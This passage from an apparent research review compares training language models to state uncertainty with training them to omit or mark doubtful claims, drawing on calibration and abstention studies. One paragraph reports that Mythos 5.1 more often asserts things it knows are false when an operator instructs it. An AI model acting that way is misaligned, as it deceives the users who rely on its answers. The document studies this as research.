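The social setting of a question also affects how models express uncertainty and how well calibrated they are. Ulmer and colleagues put 250 TriviaQA questions to commercial models in different roles, such as an employee who wants to impress a boss, a suspect under interrogation or a citizen addressing a monarch. With no role, most models expressed uncertainty either as a number or in words, or not at all. In strict hierarchies they almost always expressed it, often in both ways. Calibration also varied sharply between roles on the same questions, and calibration error reached 44% across the tests. A developer who trains a model on plain trivia questions therefore can't assume that "70%" will correspond to the same accuracy when the user claims to be the model's manager.

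Training a model to state its uncertainty therefore has to overcome a habit, but so does training it to omit doubtful claims. Ulmer and colleagues describe a test from March 2025 in which the *Columbia Journalism Review* asked chatbots to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, yet it hedged in only 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer.

Silent omission is the only one of these methods that doesn't require unfamiliar wording. The model just writes a shorter answer, and a two-sentence biography looks like any other short biography. This may give omission an advantage early in training, but the advantage probably doesn't last. LoGU addresses two problems: models leave their doubt unstated, and they attach doubt to the wrong claims. The habit of certainty explains only the first. A few thousand examples can teach a model to write "I am not sure",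 but the larger problem is learning which claims to doubt, and a model that omits claims has to learn that too.

### Doubt as a style

A model can learn to sound uncertain in ways that don't depend on its own confidence. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* warns that it might follow a rule such as "always hedge when the prompt contains rare entities". On many tests, this rule would look like self-knowledge, because models often make mistakes about rare people and places. It would fail on rare facts that the model reliably gets right and common ones that it gets wrong.

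The same paper describes a related problem with supervised finetuning. The right label depends on which facts the model can recall, but the examples stay fixed while the model changes during training. Training the model to answer "I don't know" when it can recall a fact teaches false uncertainty, and training it to state a fact plainly when it can't recall it teaches false confidence. Reinforcement learning reduces this problem because it scores the model's current outputs.

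Both difficulties can also arise when a model is trained to omit or mark doubtful fragments. It could learn a shallow rule, such as omitting dates from every biography of an obscure person. HALT's labels can also go out of date, since they come from the pretrained model's drafts. A shallow rule may even be harder to notice in a model that omits fragments, because its output contains no stated confidence to compare with accuracy.

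Kumaran and colleagues found that a model's stated confidence helps predict which questions it will decline, beyond what its token probabilities predict. This counts against the idea that stated confidence is only a style. Stated confidence correlated with the token probabilities at only about 0.3 to 0.4, so it wasn't just a noisy copy of them.

Kumaran and colleagues looked inside Gemma 3 27B for the source of both stated confidence and token confidence. A linear probe of the model's activity just before it answers explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in token confidence. It also explained much of the variation in each measure that the other did not. They conclude that both measures reflect only part of a richer internal signal. If so, finetuning could improve stated confidence by making it reflect more of that signal, which fits Guo and colleagues'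 finding that such training sharpens a structure already present in the model.

Kumaran and colleagues made Gemma decline more or less often by changing its internal activity along a direction based on token confidence. This is causal evidence about internal confidence, but the link between stated confidence and declining is still a correlation. Their models had also not been specially trained to state confidence, so the results can't show what such training preserves. Moon found a much weaker link between stated confidence and abstention in models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the strength of the link may depend on model size.

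The internal signal is also a weak predictor of whether an answer is right. In Gemma, the activity just before the answer separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.59, about the same as the 0.62 from its token probabilities. This limit applies whether the developer trains the model to state its uncertainty, mark doubtful fragments or omit them.

### What omission requires

Training a model to state its confidence can be simpler in practice than training it to omit or mark doubtful fragments. For short questions, a developer needs an answer key and a scoring rule. The trained model can then serve readers who require different levels of confidence.

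HALT needs more checking because its evaluator checks five drafts for every prompt and, in biographies, judges each fragment separately. At an average of 9.6 fragments per answer, that is about 48 judgements per prompt. The finetuning is quick in comparison, taking five to six hours on one A100 processor for the smaller models and three to four hours on eight A100s for Llama 3 70B.

The resulting model has one fixed level of caution and was trained on fragments classified only as within or beyond its ability.

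However, most of this extra work comes from the length of the answers. A developer who trains a model to state its confidence claim by claim also has to split and check long texts, as LoVeC does by dividing them into sentences and running a fact-checker. Training a model to abstain on short questions requires no splitting. When the answers are the same length, the two kinds of training need nearly the same materials, and the remaining advantage of stated confidence is that one model serves many readers.

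### Faithful uncertainty as a way out

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* argues that stating uncertainty can avoid a problem that abstention can't solve. In the studies it reviews, models separate their right answers from their wrong ones with an AUROC mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. The paper then simulates a well-calibrated model that answers 25% of questions wrongly, to measure how many right answers it must withhold to reduce that to 5%.

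To meet the 5% error target, a model with an AUROC of 0.71 loses 52% of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85 it loses about 28%, and the loss falls below 5% only when AUROC reaches 0.95. The error target seems to count wrong answers per question asked. If so, the model with an AUROC of 0.71 would give 36 right answers and 5 wrong ones per 100 questions, so about 12% of the answers it gives would still be wrong. It would have to lose far more right answers to bring that share down to 5%, about 94% of them if the confidence scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width.

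The proposed solution is to keep doubtful answers and state how doubtful they are. Suppose a model has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers and 60 are right. An abstaining model has to withhold all 100 to avoid the 40 errors, while a model that states its confidence can give them all with a suitable hedge. Under the paper's proposed definition, a hallucination is an error stated with confidence, so the 40 hedged errors would not count.

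The paper also argues that faithfulness is easier to achieve than factual accuracy. A faithful model only has to report its own confidence, which doesn't have to match the truth. A developer can measure that confidence by sampling the model again, without an answer key. This is the clearest published case against the claim that verbalized uncertainty is harder to train, at least when the goal is faithfulness.

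#### How far the argument goes

The paper says that the 60 answers in its 60% example are right if the confidence is well calibrated, but faithfulness doesn't guarantee calibration. Fixed misconceptions break that condition, and Terven and colleagues note that checking agreement between samples can miss such consistent errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* accepts these cases as "honest mistakes" that only more knowledge can fix, but they still mislead readers who rely on them.

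Stating confidence also shifts the trade-off without removing it. If a reader needs a 90% chance of being right, an answer given with 60% confidence is no more usable than a missing one, unless the reader can check it. The reader can still choose whether to use the answer, and sometimes it provides a useful lead. Someone with access to an archive can check 100 such answers and find the 60 that are right, but someone who needs a drug dose immediately has no time to check.

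One of the three objections the paper addresses is that attention to uncertainty might slow the work of making models more knowledgeable. The paper argues that the two efforts complement each other. Another objection is that users prefer decisive answers. The paper responds that a model can express doubt about only a particular date or line of code. That makes hedging less intrusive, but users may still prefer decisive answers, since participants in Do and Geyer's experiment trusted answers more when doubtful parts were omitted than when they were highlighted.

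The third objection is that the limit on which the whole argument rests may not be fixed, because models may represent the truth internally in a form that current methods can't read. Better methods would then raise AUROC, and omission would remove fewer right answers. The paper expresses doubt that one such representation covers all rare facts and cites an experiment by Joglekar and colleagues, who trained models to confess to deliberate violations of safety rules. The ability to confess didn't carry over to hallucinations. This suggests that the models lacked the information, though it might also mean that the training didn't teach them to use it.

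Some recent results are more encouraging than the paper suggests. It describes an AUROC of 0.95 as far above what any reported method achieves on questions that depend on knowledge, but the two recent models that Meyer and colleagues tested came close to or exceeded that. But the test was small, and it used trivia, which is easier than the rare facts the paper is concerned with. If results like these hold on harder questions, abstaining will lose far fewer correct answers, and the case for a third way will weaken.

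Accurately verbalizing uncertainty may be hard in practice even if it is possible in principle. The paper describes leading models as far from this goal, since they typically sound confident even when their internal confidence is low. It lists several unsolved problems, including how to preserve the pretrained model's well-calibrated signal through later training. Another is that a single number doesn't show why the model is unsure. "It depends on which Paris you mean" and "I don't remember the date" might both come with 60% confidence, but the model should ask the user a question in the first case and run a search in the second. Omission doesn't show the reason either, so expecting verbalized uncertainty to do so holds it to a higher standard than omission meets.

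### Models of autumn 2026

Little evidence has been published on the newest models, and most of it concerns abstention. Anthropic reports that when answering factual questions without access to sources, Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right and wrong answers. Its net accuracy score is slightly lower. If that score is right answers minus wrong ones, wrong answers increased slightly more than right ones.

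One would expect this result if the developer had moved the boundary between answering and abstaining without making the model better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* recommends distinguishing a moved boundary from such an improvement by comparing how many right answers two models give at the same error rate. Anthropic's comparison doesn't show which happened, because the rates of right and wrong answers both changed.

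Anthropic also describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It more often follows an operator's instructions to assert something it knows is false when it judges the harm to be low. An operator can also tell a model to sound certain, so its stated confidence is open to the same pressure. Tests with neutral prompts don't measure how well the training withstands such instructions.

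OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with the seven points the company considers most important for the safety of the launch. They cover topics such as cyberattacks, attempts to get around the model's safeguards, and the monitoring of its reasoning. None of them concerns calibration, meaning whether the model's confidence in a factual answer matches its accuracy.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust* makes a wider comparison, using published results on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions. Most of the leading models seldom refuse and make many errors, while the more cautious ones lose many right answers. No model comes near the ideal of answering many questions with few errors. These results date from 2025, so they don't cover this autumn's models. The small test by Meyer and colleagues remains better evidence that recent models can state useful confidence without special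 finetuning, but it didn't include Mythos 5.1 or Astra.

### For which answers the claim holds

The evidence doesn't show that stated confidence is generally harder to train for short questions with one checkable answer. The labels are the same as for abstention, the scoring rule is simple, and the main methods reach a low calibration error on familiar kinds of questions with little loss of accuracy. Stated confidence is harder to train in a narrow sense when a wrong answer would do serious and equal harm to every reader. Training can then focus on a single boundary between answering and abstaining, and in the maths experiment this worked better than applying a cut-off to a confidence scale.

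For calculations and programs, verbalized uncertainty is plausibly harder to train than omission, but this hasn't been tested. A model trained to omit only has to find the point where it should stop, while a model that states its confidence has to estimate at each step the probability that everything so far is correct. Marking everything after the first doubtful step should be about as easy to train as omission, because it also requires finding only one point.

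That shortcut doesn't work for biographies and similar texts. A doubtful claim can stand between two well-known ones, so the model has to judge each claim separately, whether it states its uncertainty, omits the claim or marks it. Numbers are probably still somewhat harder to train than omissions or marks at one cut-off, because they must be accurate across the whole scale. LoVeC's results suggest that the difference isn't prohibitive, since its sentence scores were well calibrated even on biographies, which it wasn't trained on.

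The claim that verbalized uncertainty is harder to train is most convincing for fluent hedges. Training a model to write them involves everything that training it to state a number does, and the developer must also choose words that readers will interpret as intended, attach them to the right claim, and keep their meaning consistent across conversations. The developer can avoid much of this difficulty by training the model to produce a number and using a fixed table to turn it into a phrase, but the prose will be less natural.
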